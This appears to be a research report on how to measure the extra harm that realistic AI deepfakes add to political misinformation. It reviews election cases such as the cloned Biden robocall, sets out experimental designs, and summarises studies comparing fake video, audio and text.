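A developer deciding whether to release a video generator should compare the harm expected if it releases the model with the harm expected if it doesn't. Other companies' public tools would be available either way, so they belong in the baseline. If the developer is choosing between publishing the model's weights and offering access through a service it controls, the controlled service is the baseline. Knowing the added harm is not enough to make the decision. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to weigh a release's risks against its benefits and does not cover risks that nobody has thought of.

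A government deciding whether to change election law or pay for more fact-checking needs to know the total harm added by all the generators, which requires a pre-AI baseline. An official who looked only at the seven separate increases of 0.8 points might conclude that there was no problem to address.

Developers have not settled on one approach. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments but could reconsider its own safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. These frameworks mostly concern dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but makers of video generators face the same choice.

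*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Evaluators could avoid much of the confusion by publishing two figures: one for how much harm the model adds beyond the tools available today, and one for how much AI has added since a fixed date. The second will be less certain because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Audiences have changed too, since they now know about deepfakes.

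### What 78 election cases would have cost without AI

Kapoor and Narayanan's study for the Knight First Amendment Institute in effect uses the paid human forger as its baseline. They examined all 78 uses of AI that a WIRED magazine project had recorded in elections around the world in 2024. They judged that someone intended to deceive in 39 of them. The others included parody, chatbots that gave voters wrong answers, and open uses in campaigns. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a voice clone to speak to voters.

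For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for example by hiring a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. In one case, Donald Trump had shared images suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. They point out that an editor could have added an endorsement to an existing photograph of Swift, and that a campaign could have handed out free T-shirts at a rally and photographed the people wearing them. Two of the images Trump shared were real photographs of a supporter who liked Swift.

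The 39 cases seem to include four financial scams, which Kapoor and Narayanan regard as a separate problem. That would leave 35 deceptive uses in political communication. Kapoor and Narayanan also found that WIRED had recorded one video as AI-generated when it featured a hired actor.

Replacement cost is a quick way to find out whether someone could have made a fake without AI, but it doesn't measure the fake's effect on an audience. If an editor could have made an equally realistic version of every fake for $300, AI added little to what a campaign could do, but the realistic versions might still have misled many more people than crude ones. If the editor's version would have been visibly cruder, a low price doesn't show that it would have worked as well. The study is therefore better evidence about how much AI adds than about how much realism adds.

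### The cloned Biden robocall

In one of the best-documented cases, thousands of potential voters received a recorded telephone call imitating President Joe Biden two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary in January 2024. The voice urged them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the call, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, fined him $6 million.

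The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) gives enough detail to check the replacement-cost estimate. Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, the magician Paul Carpenter, at 8:57 on Saturday morning. Carpenter used ElevenLabs software and sent back two versions of the audio at 10:13. He received $150. On Sunday evening a calling company placed 9,581 calls with the recording.

Carpenter told NBC News, in a story reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the audio took less than 20 minutes and cost $1 to make. Reuters reported that Kramer said he paid $500 to have the calls sent. Sending the calls therefore cost more than three times as much as making the audio, even including Carpenter's fee.

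Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a voice impersonator could have made the recording about as easily. The record supports them on cost, because Kramer paid a person $150 anyway and an impersonator might have charged only a little more. Speed was probably not decisive either, because Kramer had the script ready about 33 hours before he wanted the calls to begin, which might have been enough time for an impersonator to record it.

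It is harder to judge whether the software made the scheme easier to keep secret. Kramer had planned to keep quiet until after the next state's primary, but Carpenter went to the press first, according to Fortune (2024). An impersonator could also have gone to the press. The software was simple enough that Kramer could perhaps have made the audio alone, leaving no accomplice to talk. But the FCC also traced the calls through the telephone companies to the calling company and its client, so making the audio alone would not have hidden who distributed it.

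Much of the deception did not depend on the voice. Kramer had the calls display a phone number linked to a former state party chair who was running a campaign for Biden, and explained that people are more likely to answer a New Hampshire number. The fine was for this false caller ID, which would have been just as illegal with a human impersonator. WBUR (2024) reported that Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, also settled with the FCC.

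Other defences were less effective. Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that a jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. But within three weeks of the calls, the FCC confirmed that existing limits on artificial voices in phone calls cover AI-generated ones.

The effect on voters remains unclear. According to Fortune, Kramer denied that the call had suppressed turnout and noted that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate. The wide margin shows that the call did not change the winner, but some people may still have stayed at home. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that many recipients would believe the president was phoning to ask them not to vote. Their doubt is plausible, but it would apply equally to a call from an impersonator. Estimating what the clone added would require comparing how voters respond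 to the cloned voice and to an impersonator's.

### What a price leaves out

Kapoor and Narayanan judged the costs themselves, and they had already predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation catastrophe. An evaluator repeating the study could ask several freelancers for price quotes without telling them the study's purpose, and publish the range. Outside reviewers could also help, if they check the figures carefully. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* tested its review process by giving one cybersecurity expert twelve estimates, three of them deliberately falsified. Still, the costs in the election study would have to be far off to change its conclusion for a national campaign, which could easily afford thousands of dollars for a video.

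The conclusion is less secure for people who have little money or want many fakes. Making a separate fake for each of 500 local candidates would cost $150,000 at $300 each, but only $500 at the $1 each that Carpenter reported. The method prices one fake at a time, so it doesn't account for this difference.

A price in dollars also omits the difficulty of finding a skilled person who will do the job and keep quiet about it. Ovadya and Whittlestone include access to talent among the things that determine whether people can misuse a capability in practice. They also ask how well a new tool fits an existing operation. Before AI, people who ran fake accounts often used photographs of real people, which anyone could trace with a reverse image search. A generated face avoids that problem and fits into the same operation. A replacement-cost estimate would miss this advantage, since a stolen photograph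 costs nothing.

The 78 cases also date from 2024, and past uses may be a poor guide to what later tools allow. Ovadya and Whittlestone warned against inferring safety from a lack of misuse so far, because people first have to learn about a capability, turn it into something usable, and find it worth using. In 2019, when they wrote, one technique for changing a speaker's expressions in real time had existed for three years, but no one had turned it into an easy-to-use product.

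Kapoor and Narayanan reply that similar alarms in 2019, 2020 and 2023 proved unfounded, and that better tools do not increase demand for false claims. The failed predictions are a good reason to doubt the next one. The argument about demand supports a forecast better than the cost estimates do, because it does not depend on how good the tools were in 2024. But as with the savings rumour, it seems weaker for false claims about when to vote or who is still running.

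Repeating the cost estimates after each major election would show whether the conclusion still holds. A human impersonator could easily have replaced the AI voice in the Biden robocall because the call was a single recording. If an AI voice had instead held a three-minute conversation on each of the 9,581 calls, an impersonator would have needed about 480 hours to do the same.

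## Designing an experiment that isolates realism

An evaluator can measure how many more people a realistic fake misleads than a crude one by randomly assigning people to different versions of the same lie and comparing what they believe afterwards. Cost estimates and case records can't show this difference. The versions of the lie should match in everything except form. If the realistic one also makes a stronger claim, runs longer or seems to come from a more trusted source, the evaluator will wrongly attribute the effect of those differences to realism.

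### One lie in six forms

The evaluator begins by fixing the false claim, the speaker, the running time, the caption and the account that posts it. For the savings rumour, an actor could again play a fictional finance minister, the caption could read "Minister confirms savings freeze", and the source could be an invented local news page. Each participant then goes at random into one of six groups, or arms:

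- No exposure: people see an unrelated post of about the same length. Their answers show how many would have believed in a freeze anyway.
- Text: the written post from the opening example.
- Decontextualised media: the old footage of a bank queue.
- Cheap fake: the interview with "not" cut out.
- Ordinary deepfake: an amateur has made the minister say the words with a free tool.
- Best available deepfake: a skilled team has done the same with the best tools it can get.

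Suppose belief in the freeze is 8% with no exposure, 20% after the text, 23% after the old footage, 26% after the cheap fake, 25% after the ordinary deepfake and 29% after the best one. These invented figures give the following differences.

| Subtraction | Points | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Text minus no exposure | 12 | The effect of the lie in its cheapest form |
| Decontextualised media minus text | 3 | What genuine but irrelevant footage adds |
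| Cheap fake minus decontextualised media | 3 | What apparently hearing the minister say it adds |
| Ordinary deepfake minus cheap fake | −1 | What an amateur gains by using AI instead of an editor |
| Best deepfake minus ordinary deepfake | 4 | What better AI adds |
| Best deepfake minus cheap fake | 3 | What the most realistic fake adds over a crude one |
| Best deepfake minus no exposure | 21 | The total effect of the lie |

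An experiment that compared only the best deepfake with no exposure would find a 21-point effect, seven times what the best deepfake adds over the cheap fake. Without a no-exposure group, though, researchers can't tell what people would have believed anyway. Weikmann and colleagues used a genuine interview with von der Leyen as their baseline, and people who watched it still rated their agreement with the false statement about her at 3.47 out of 7 on average. They may have held that belief already, or they may have inferred it from the interview, in which she stressed Christian values.

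The cheap fake is the hardest version to match because an editor can only use words that the speaker really said. Weikmann and colleagues put the same caption on all three of their fakes, but the spoken words differed. Their cheap fake used real audio of von der Leyen saying that Christian refugees were welcome, while a voice imitator in the deepfake said that such refugees from Ukraine were "particularly welcome". Any difference in belief between the two could therefore come partly from the wording or the voice. An evaluator can avoid the difference in wording by editing the cheap fake first and having both deepfakes repeat its sentence. The editor should use interviews that weren't scripted for the edit, or the cheap fake will be unusually smooth.

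Researchers must similarly decide how to write the text version. For *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021), Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues used a transcript with descriptions of what the video showed. This kept the information constant, but they acknowledge that a transcript may persuade less than an article would, which would exaggerate the advantage of video. A post written the way a liar would write it is a better baseline for measuring uplift.

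A result from ten-second clips may not hold for a two-minute speech, because pictures and words may work at different speeds. *An Image is Worth 40.38 Words* (Ciccarone, 2025) combined partisan footage and partisan scripts in news clips of about 30 seconds or two minutes, using a generated voice to keep the delivery the same. The footage affected viewers' emotions quickly, while the script changed their attitudes only in the longer clips.

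The two deepfakes represent different kinds of makers. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, researchers had a first-year undergraduate quickly make political deepfakes with easily available online tools, which is a good model for the ordinary version. The best version might need a visual-effects artist, standard editing software and a look-alike actor as well as AI. The evaluator should record the tools and date for both, because the quality of today's best deepfakes may soon be ordinary.

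If the speaker is an actor, the evaluator can add a seventh arm that uses a genuine recording of the actor saying the words. The evaluator can then estimate the most that realism could add to the lie being tested. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, filmed an actor as a fictional official admitting to a bribe, made a deepfake from the same script, and made a control version in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words.

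### Checking which fake looks real

A clip called a "deepfake" isn't necessarily realistic, as the von der Leyen videos showed. Before the main experiment, a separate group of people should rate how closely each clip resembles a genuine recording. The groups must be separate because people who have inspected clips for flaws won't watch the next one normally.

The raters should see fakes mixed with genuine clips and judge sound as well as picture. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) reports that people recognised 83% of deepfakes of Donald Trump and Joe Biden that used a voice actor, but only 72% of the versions with a computer-generated voice.

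Raters may also call a clip fake because its claim is absurd. The WashU news release *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes a test in which 89% of people spotted a fake of Trump announcing his resignation, but only 21% spotted one of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about tax. Comparing only clips that make the same claim in the same words largely removes this problem.

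About 63 ratings per clip are enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). With 24 claims and three altered videos of each, the experiment needs about 4,500 ratings, or 450 people who judge ten clips each. If a "best" deepfake doesn't look more real than the crude fake, the evaluator should improve it before continuing. The evaluator should not discard a crude fake for looking too good, because a real forger would gladly use it and the remaining comparisons would exaggerate uplift.

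Even after a successful pretest, the cheap fake and the deepfake differ in ways other than realism, such as camera angle or the rhythm of speech. Wegmann and colleagues avoided most of these differences by using a single recording and replacing only the face, only the voice, or both. An evaluator could also take the best deepfake and add flaws to a copy, such as a slight lag between lips and sound. Comparing the effects of the two versions would isolate realism almost completely, but it would reveal less about uplift because a forger would rarely choose to make the flawed version.

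### Using many false claims

A result from one clip may reflect something peculiar to that clip. Groh and colleagues suggest that earlier research on deepfakes gave mixed results partly because each experiment used few examples. Their own main set had 32 speeches, and Wittenberg and colleagues used 72 messages.

Adding participants can't make up for testing too few claims. If the advantage of realism varies between claims with a standard deviation of 0.10, a perfect estimate for one claim would still leave the average across claims uncertain by about 0.20 in either direction. With 25 claims, that uncertainty would fall to about 0.04.

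The evaluator could draw claims from fact-checkers' archives so that they resemble lies people tell. The selection could include both dull and startling claims. Wittenberg and colleagues took their messages from a database of political advertisements and from widely viewed YouTube clips. They showed each person several messages, no two on similar topics, and chose the form of each at random. Their analysis also allowed the effect to vary between messages.

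Showing each person several claims saves money, but someone who notices one fake may start looking for others. The evaluator should therefore mix in genuine posts, randomise the order, and check whether the results for the first claim differ from those for later ones.

### From believing a clip to acting on it

The outcomes form a ladder from judging the clip to acting on it. For the savings rumour, the measurements might be as follows.

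| Outcome | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Believability | Did the minister say these words? |
| Misperception | Will the government restrict withdrawals this month? |
| Attitude | How much do you trust the minister? |
| Sharing | Does the person press the share button? |
| Behaviour | Does the person open a guide to withdrawing savings? |
| Delayed follow-up | What does the person believe and feel a week later? |

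Murphy, de Saint Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *What do we study when we study misinformation*, found that most experiments took belief as the main outcome and that few directly investigated changes in behaviour. An evaluator should measure behaviour even if attitudes haven't moved. Ciccarone found evidence that short clips of Republican-leaning footage made people less likely to donate to a pro-immigrant charity, although the clips didn't change their views on immigration policy.

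Measuring misperception requires several questions, including some about true statements so that the false claim doesn't stand out. Weikmann and colleagues asked about four false statements and found an effect only for the one closest to the video's content. They acknowledge that this question somewhat resembled one that checked whether people had understood the clip. A question about a consequence of the claim, such as restrictions on withdrawals, is a better test of belief than one that repeats the minister's sentence.

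A fictional minister makes some of these outcomes harder to measure, because participants have no savings in a fictional country. Clark and Lewandowsky warn that the use of fiction may have left their participants unsure how to treat the video as evidence. For the behavioural outcome, an evaluator could use a different claim. For instance, an actor playing the head of a charity could seem to admit wasting donations, and participants would then decide how much of a small bonus to give that charity.

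The follow-up matters because the difference between crude and realistic fakes could grow or shrink over time. Weikmann and colleagues mention the sleeper effect, in which people reject a message at first but later forget why and remember only what it said. If this happens more with crude fakes, an experiment that stops after ten minutes will overstate the advantage of realism. Wittenberg (2023) compared video with text immediately and again several days later. *Analyzing pathways to persuasion* (Zimmerman, 2023) reports that the study involved more than 2,000 people. A comparison of crude and realistic fakes could use the same two-stage design.

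### Asking without raising suspicion

Asking people "Is this real?" makes them look for flaws they might otherwise have ignored. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023), some people watched five genuine clips of the actor Tom Cruise, while others watched four of them and a deepfake. When the researchers asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary, 34.1% of the first group and 32.9% of the second said yes. The researchers told a third group beforehand that at least one clip was a deepfake. Only 21.6% of that group picked out only the deepfake, and many said genuine clips were fake.

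Groh and colleagues asked 200 people what came to mind after each item. Viewers expressed suspicion about 32% of the deepfake videos, compared with the 72% that people recognised in the experiment with a direct question. The gap overstates the effect of asking, since someone can have doubts without writing them down. Seeing an obvious deepfake first also raised the rate at which people expressed suspicion about genuine items by 6.3 percentage points.

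Asking people directly whether a post is fake could exaggerate the advantage of realism, because it prompts them to look for flaws, and crude fakes have more of them. It could also hide the advantage if people become so suspicious that they reject everything. The evaluator should describe the study as research on news and leave the word "deepfake" out of the introduction. The survey can start with an open question about the post, then measure misperception and attitude, and only then ask whether the minister really said the words. Clark and Lewandowsky likewise asked whether the official was guilty before asking whether the video was fake.

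Wittenberg and colleagues report asking participants who had seen a message how believable it was before asking about their attitudes. This treated the video and text groups the same, but the control group gave its attitudes without first being asked about believability, which may have affected comparisons with it. An evaluator who suspects such an effect can ask a random subset of participants the questions in a different order.

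### Letting people scroll past

Most experiments make everyone watch the whole clip. This isolates the clip's effect on someone who sees it, but doesn't show whether realism makes people stop scrolling, watch to the end or share. Wittenberg and colleagues raise this limitation for video and text, and it applies equally to crude and realistic fakes.

Suppose that 1,000 people come across each version of the savings video in their feeds. The crude one makes 200 of them stop and watch, and misleads 20% of those viewers. The realistic one makes 300 stop, and misleads 22%. An experiment that made everyone watch would find a difference of two percentage points. In the feed, the realistic video misleads 66 people and the crude one 40, and most of the extra 26 are misled because more people stopped to watch.

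Researchers can use a simulated feed to measure how much harm realism adds to a fake. In a study described by WashU, the political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger built a page resembling Facebook, with genuine news stories about the candidates in a presidential primary. Some participants also saw a fabricated scandal about Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, audio, text or a skit by an impersonator. Others saw an attack ad or no fake. The researchers saved the task of telling real clips from fake ones for a second experiment.

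The evaluator would randomly assign each person one version of the savings post, put it in the same slot of everyone's feed, and record how long they watched, whether they turned on the sound, and whether they shared it. The analysis should include everyone who received the feed, even those who scrolled past the post. People who stop for a polished clip may differ from people who stop for a crude one, so comparing only the viewers would undo the random assignment.

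An experiment could give half of the participants a feed in which they can skip the clip, and require the other half to watch it. Researchers could then measure how realism affects viewers in the group required to watch, and how many people choose to watch in the group using the feed.

A free-choice design, in which people pick what to open from a list, comes closer to measuring preference. When Wittenberg let people choose, they showed no consistent preference for video over text, although political videos attracted more interest on Facebook. But what people pick from a list may not tell us much about realism, because a crude fake and a polished one can look the same in a thumbnail. Realism is more likely to affect how long people watch and whether they share.

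Small differences in sharing can compound as a post spreads. If each viewer of the crude fake passes it to an average of 0.5 new viewers, and those viewers share it at the same rate, its total audience will eventually be twice the original audience. If the average is 0.6 for the realistic fake, its total audience will be 2.5 times the original. A simulated feed in which nobody else sees what a participant shares can measure the sharing rate, but not whether that rate would stay the same as the post spread.

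### How many people to recruit

The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference the evaluator wants to detect. A common standard is to have an 80% chance of finding a real difference, called 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two equal groups, the number in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. Wittenberg and colleagues estimated that video changed attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations more than text did in their study of political advertisements. If realism has an effect of that size, the experiment needs about 2,450 people per arm, or 14,700 for all six.

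Weikmann and colleagues had about 200 people per arm and had planned for the large differences in credibility that earlier studies had found. An experiment of that size has 80% power only for differences of about 0.28 standard deviations or more. If the true difference is 0.08, the chance of detecting it is roughly 13%. To reach significance, the measured difference would have to be at least 0.20, about two and a half times the true difference.

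The evaluator can recruit fewer people by having each person judge four unrelated claims. The 14,700 judgements then require about 3,700 people, provided that each person's answers to different claims are roughly independent. The evaluator can also put 2,450 people in each of the two most important arms, the best deepfake and the cheap fake, and 1,000 in each of the others. This design needs 8,900 people who judge one claim each, and can still detect a difference of about 0.13 between any two of the smaller arms.

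Researchers also need to recruit extra people because some will fail screening checks. Of the 8,381 people who entered the first study by Wittenberg and colleagues, only 4,629 passed the checks that they could see and hear a video. Everyone took these checks before the researchers assigned them to groups, so the losses couldn't create differences between the groups. Removing people after assignment is riskier. Clark and Lewandowsky excluded participants who failed a question about the clip they had just watched, and their first experiment ended with 100 people in the control group and 75 in the deepfake group. The people who remained may have been more attentive in one group than in the other.

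Still more people drop out before a follow-up. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), between 70% and 77% of each group returned for it. To keep 2,450 people per arm at a 70% return rate, an evaluator has to start with 3,500 per arm.

The evaluator should also name the main comparison and the main outcome in advance. Six arms make 15 pairs, and testing each pair on six outcomes makes 90 tests. Even if realism had no effect on anything, about four or five of those tests would probably look significant by chance.

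### When the experiment finds no difference

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with zero effect, but they may be equally compatible with an effect that matters. Weikmann and colleagues found no significant difference in misperception between their deepfake and their cheap fake, but the 95% confidence interval was wide. The deepfake could have raised agreement with the false statement by anywhere from 0.74 points less to 0.27 points more than the cheap fake on the seven-point scale. A difference of 0.08 standard deviations would be only about 0.15 points on that scale, which falls within the interval.

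To show that realism adds little, the evaluator has to choose the largest difference that would count as negligible before the experiment, then run an equivalence test. The test rules out a larger difference in either direction if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits. If the limit is 0.08 standard deviations and the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires about 2,680 people per arm. An evaluator who only needs to rule out that realism adds more than 0.08, and not that it has a negative effect, needs about 1,930 per arm.

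The limit should be based on harm, and standard deviations are a poor unit for that. If 30% of people believe the claim after seeing the crude fake, 0.08 standard deviations is about 3.7 percentage points. An equivalence test with a limit of five points, the threshold suggested earlier for a serious increase in false belief, would need about 1,440 people per arm. A limit of one point, the threshold for a negligible increase, would need about 36,000 per arm. Most evaluators could therefore recruit enough people to show that the effect of realism isn't serious, but very few could recruit enough to show that it is negligible.

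### Consent, debriefing and containment

Participants can't give fully informed consent, because telling them which posts are false would ruin the experiment. In *Conducting ethical misinformation research*, Murphy and Greene (2023) say researchers must balance deception with informed consent, and they call effective debriefing essential. Researchers can at least use the consent form to warn participants that some material may be inaccurate and to promise an explanation at the end. The wording should be the same in every arm, since even a mild warning may raise suspicion.

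Many researchers do less than this, or at least don't report it. *Best practices for ethical conduct of misinformation research* (Greene, de Saint Laurent and colleagues, 2022) found that fewer than 30% of papers on misinformation reported any debriefing, and that almost none checked whether it worked. Even after a standard debrief, people who have seen political misinformation often remain worse informed than if they had never seen it, according to *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (2024).

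A good debrief is specific. Weikmann and colleagues showed participants the real video and the web page it came from, gave advice on spotting manipulation, and had them confirm that they understood von der Leyen had never made the statement. The evaluator can then ask about the false claim again and compare the answers with those of the no-exposure arm. If the debrief has worked, the two sets of answers should pass the same kind of equivalence test as before. The recruitment company can send the correction to people who close the browser halfway through, since they need it too.

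The delayed follow-up conflicts with debriefing participants promptly. If they learn the truth on the first day, the follow-up measures the effect of the debrief instead of the effect of the fake. But nobody should spend a week believing that the government is about to freeze their savings. A reasonable compromise is to delay the debrief only for inconsequential claims about fictional people, and to send it to everyone after a week, including those who skip the follow-up.

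Fictional speakers also reduce the damage if a clip spreads outside the study. Clark and Lewandowsky made their own deepfakes with consenting actors, which also ensured that no participant had seen the clips before. Lewis and colleagues used a public deepfake of Tom Cruise and had to exclude 13 people who already knew it. Weikmann and colleagues used a real politician because they considered it necessary for relevance. They got ethics board approval and gave other researchers only watermarked copies.

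A visible watermark would reveal to participants that the clips are fake. To limit copying, the evaluator can instead stream the clips from a page that requires a login, disable downloads and close the page when the study ends. Participants could still film the screen, so the clips shouldn't name a real bank, and a study that uses a real candidate shouldn't run just before an election.

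## Experiments comparing video with text

The largest experiments on what video adds to a message compare video with text. Genuine video is moderately more believable than a transcript of the same words, but only slightly more persuasive. Fake video had no such advantage in experiments with the deepfakes of 2020 to 2023, probably in part because viewers noticed its flaws. The deepfake results are therefore a poor guide to how fakes with few flaws would compare with text.

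### Genuine clips and their transcripts

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 7,609 Americans in the spring of 2021. The first used 48 professionally made political advertisements on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage. The second used 24 popular YouTube clips about the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers assigned each person up to four messages. For each message, they randomly chose whether the person would watch the video, read a detailed transcript or see nothing.

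People then answered questions on five-point scales. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, they were asked whether he had really said that public colleges should be free, which measures believability, and whether they themselves agreed, which measures persuasion. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Political advertisements | Covid-19 clips |
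|---|---|---|
| Believability, video over text | 0.26 (0.23 to 0.30) | 0.28 (0.23 to 0.33) |
| Attitudes, video over text | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | 0.11 (0.07 to 0.16) |
| Attitudes, text over no message | 0.07 (0.04 to 0.11) | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) |
| Intention to share, video over text | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.10) | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) |
| Interest in learning more, video over text | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.04) | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) |

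Across the 72 messages, video's largest advantage over text in persuasion was smaller than its smallest advantage in believability. The estimates for individual messages look a little more alike than they really are, because the statistical model pulls them towards the average. Age, party and political knowledge made no consistent difference.

### A tiny effect or a doubled one

Video's advantage in persuasion can look negligible or large, depending on how one reports it. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.25 points on the five-point scale, an effect of 0.08 standard deviations is a tenth of a point. One person in ten moving one step along the scale, while the other nine didn't move, would produce the same average change.

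But the transcripts of the advertisements moved attitudes by only 0.07 standard deviations, so the videos moved them by about 0.15 in total, roughly twice as much. For the Covid-19 clips, the total was 0.25, or 1.8 times the 0.14 for text.

The absolute figure is more useful than the ratio for estimating harm, and more reliable. The true effect of the advertisement transcripts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.11. If the total effect of the videos was 0.15, they were between 1.4 and nearly four times as persuasive as the transcripts. The ratio would probably be lower if people had read a well-written article instead of a transcript.

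Whether believability or persuasion matters more depends on the lie. Learning that Sanders wants free college doesn't give someone a new reason to want it too, so it isn't surprising that believing the clips changed few attitudes. But a saver who believes that the finance minister has announced a freeze has a reason to go to the bank. For false claims about events, the effect on belief is therefore a better guide to harm than the effect on attitudes. The effect on belief isn't small, since an increase of 0.26 standard deviations would be about 12 percentage points if 30% of people believed the written version of a claim.

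The study used genuine clips, so it measures how much the video format itself adds over text. That is roughly the most a flawless fake with a similar message could add. The study doesn't show how much actual fakes add, and Wittenberg and colleagues call for the same test with both deepfakes and simple edits.

The limit could also be different for a startling lie. Few people would be surprised to read that Sanders supports free college, so the video could do little to make the claim more believable. People may want more proof of a savings freeze, in which case video would add more. But they may reject a sufficiently absurd claim in any form.

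### Fake scandals as video, audio and text

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested fabrications, using new deepfakes they made with industry partners and a professional actor. Their first experiment used a simulated Facebook feed and a fabricated scandal about Elizabeth Warren.

According to WashU, 5,724 people took part in the experiment in the autumn of 2020. A fake scandal about Elizabeth Warren deceived 42% of those who saw it as a video, 44% of those who heard it as audio and 42% of those who read it. The video made people slightly more negative about Warren than the audio or text did, but the differences were not significant. The video was not significantly more damaging than an ordinary attack advertisement either.

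If the researchers divided people evenly among the six versions of the feed, each version had about 950 people. The margin of error on the difference between video and text would then be about four percentage points either way. Video could still have had a small advantage, but a large one is unlikely. If video had the same advantage in believability over text as the genuine clips in Wittenberg and colleagues' study, it would have deceived about 55% of viewers instead of 42%.

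Groh and colleagues suggest that the fakes may not have got this benefit because some viewers noticed distortions or signs of satire, such as comic timing, while others knew how easy it is to manipulate a video. Barari and colleagues emphasise party loyalty, because they found that people tend to doubt a scandal about their own party whatever the evidence.

Other experiments have given mixed results. Groh and colleagues describe one in which three false news stories were more credible as video than as text or audio. In another, a deepfake of a Dutch politician was no more persuasive than the text alone. In a third, people who watched deepfakes of politicians were no more likely to report false memories than people who read the same false news.

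In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) compared text with AI-generated still images and with real footage taken out of context. In December 2023, they showed 982 US adults mock news articles containing two false claims: that a missile had struck MH370, the airliner that disappeared in 2014, and that the presidents of Russia and Ukraine had agreed on a peace deal.

For the MH370 claim, neither real footage nor AI-generated images made the article more credible than text did. For the peace deal, real footage was more credible than text and made people more willing to engage with the article. The AI-generated images rarely did better than text on either topic. Flawless video can therefore make some lies more believable, but not all.

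### Why extra detail can expose a fake

People can judge a false quotation only by whether the speaker would say such a thing, but with a fake video they can also judge whether the voice sounds right, the face moves naturally and the lips match the words. Wegmann and colleagues explain that deepfake software has to estimate the shape, movement and lighting of a face and then align the sound with the picture. A mistake at any of these steps can give the fake away.

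Groh and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 2,215 participants, using genuine and fabricated speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. In the first, 501 people tried to identify the fakes, which were recorded by voice actors. The researchers told them that half of the speeches were fake and, after each answer, whether they were right.

In the third experiment, 1,006 people did a similar task with computer-generated voices, but received no feedback and did not know how many fakes to expect. In the fifth, 200 people wrote down what came to mind, and the researchers counted how often participants expressed suspicion.

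| Form | Correct answers, actors' voices | Correct answers, generated voices | Fakes that drew suspicion | Genuine speeches that drew suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% | 7% | 5% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% | 13% | 9% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% | 32% | 6% |

People who read only a transcript did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Each added channel improved accuracy, more for fabricated speeches than for genuine ones. In the third experiment, video with sound raised accuracy over a transcript by 27 percentage points for fabricated speeches and 12 points for genuine ones.

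In the fifth experiment, people were only slightly more likely to express suspicion about a fake transcript than about a genuine one, but they were about five times as likely to express it about a fake video as about a genuine one. The 93% of readers who expressed no suspicion about a fake transcript did not necessarily believe the false quotations.

The picture and the voice together seem to raise more suspicion than their separate effects would predict. Silent videos with subtitles drew suspicion about 18% of the time, and audio 13%. If the picture and the voice had each added independently to the suspicion raised by the words alone, fake videos with sound should have drawn suspicion about 23% of the time, but they drew it 32% of the time. Some of the difference may come from lips that don't match the speech, which people can notice only when they can both see and hear the speaker. Some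 may also be chance, since the experiment was small.

In the fourth experiment, Groh and colleagues avoided visual flaws by using genuine footage of the two presidents. They replaced the voice in some clips with an actor's, then asked 206 people whose voice it was. The actor's voice was more convincing with the footage. People identified it as an actor's about 85% of the time when they only heard it, and about 75% of the time when they also saw the footage.

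Fake video could have two opposite effects, because people trust what they can see but also notice what looks wrong. This may explain why video helped the genuine clips in Wittenberg and colleagues' study but not the fake ones in Barari and colleagues'. If the two effects roughly cancelled out in 2020, fakes should gain an advantage over text as their flaws disappear. At most, they might approach the 55% implied by the genuine clips.

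That figure combines two studies that used different messages and questions, so it is a hypothesis to test rather than a forecast. The figure would be wrong if party loyalty, rather than visible flaws, kept the video from doing better than text. A genuine recording of an actor, as suggested for the savings experiment, could show which explanation is right. If the recording convinces no more people than the text does, better deepfakes won't either.

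### Voices without pictures

Audio gives listeners less to check than video does, but it still seems to prove who is speaking. Barari and colleagues found that fake audio deceived 44% of listeners, not significantly more than text did. Like their video result, this finding dates from 2020, and synthetic voices have improved since.

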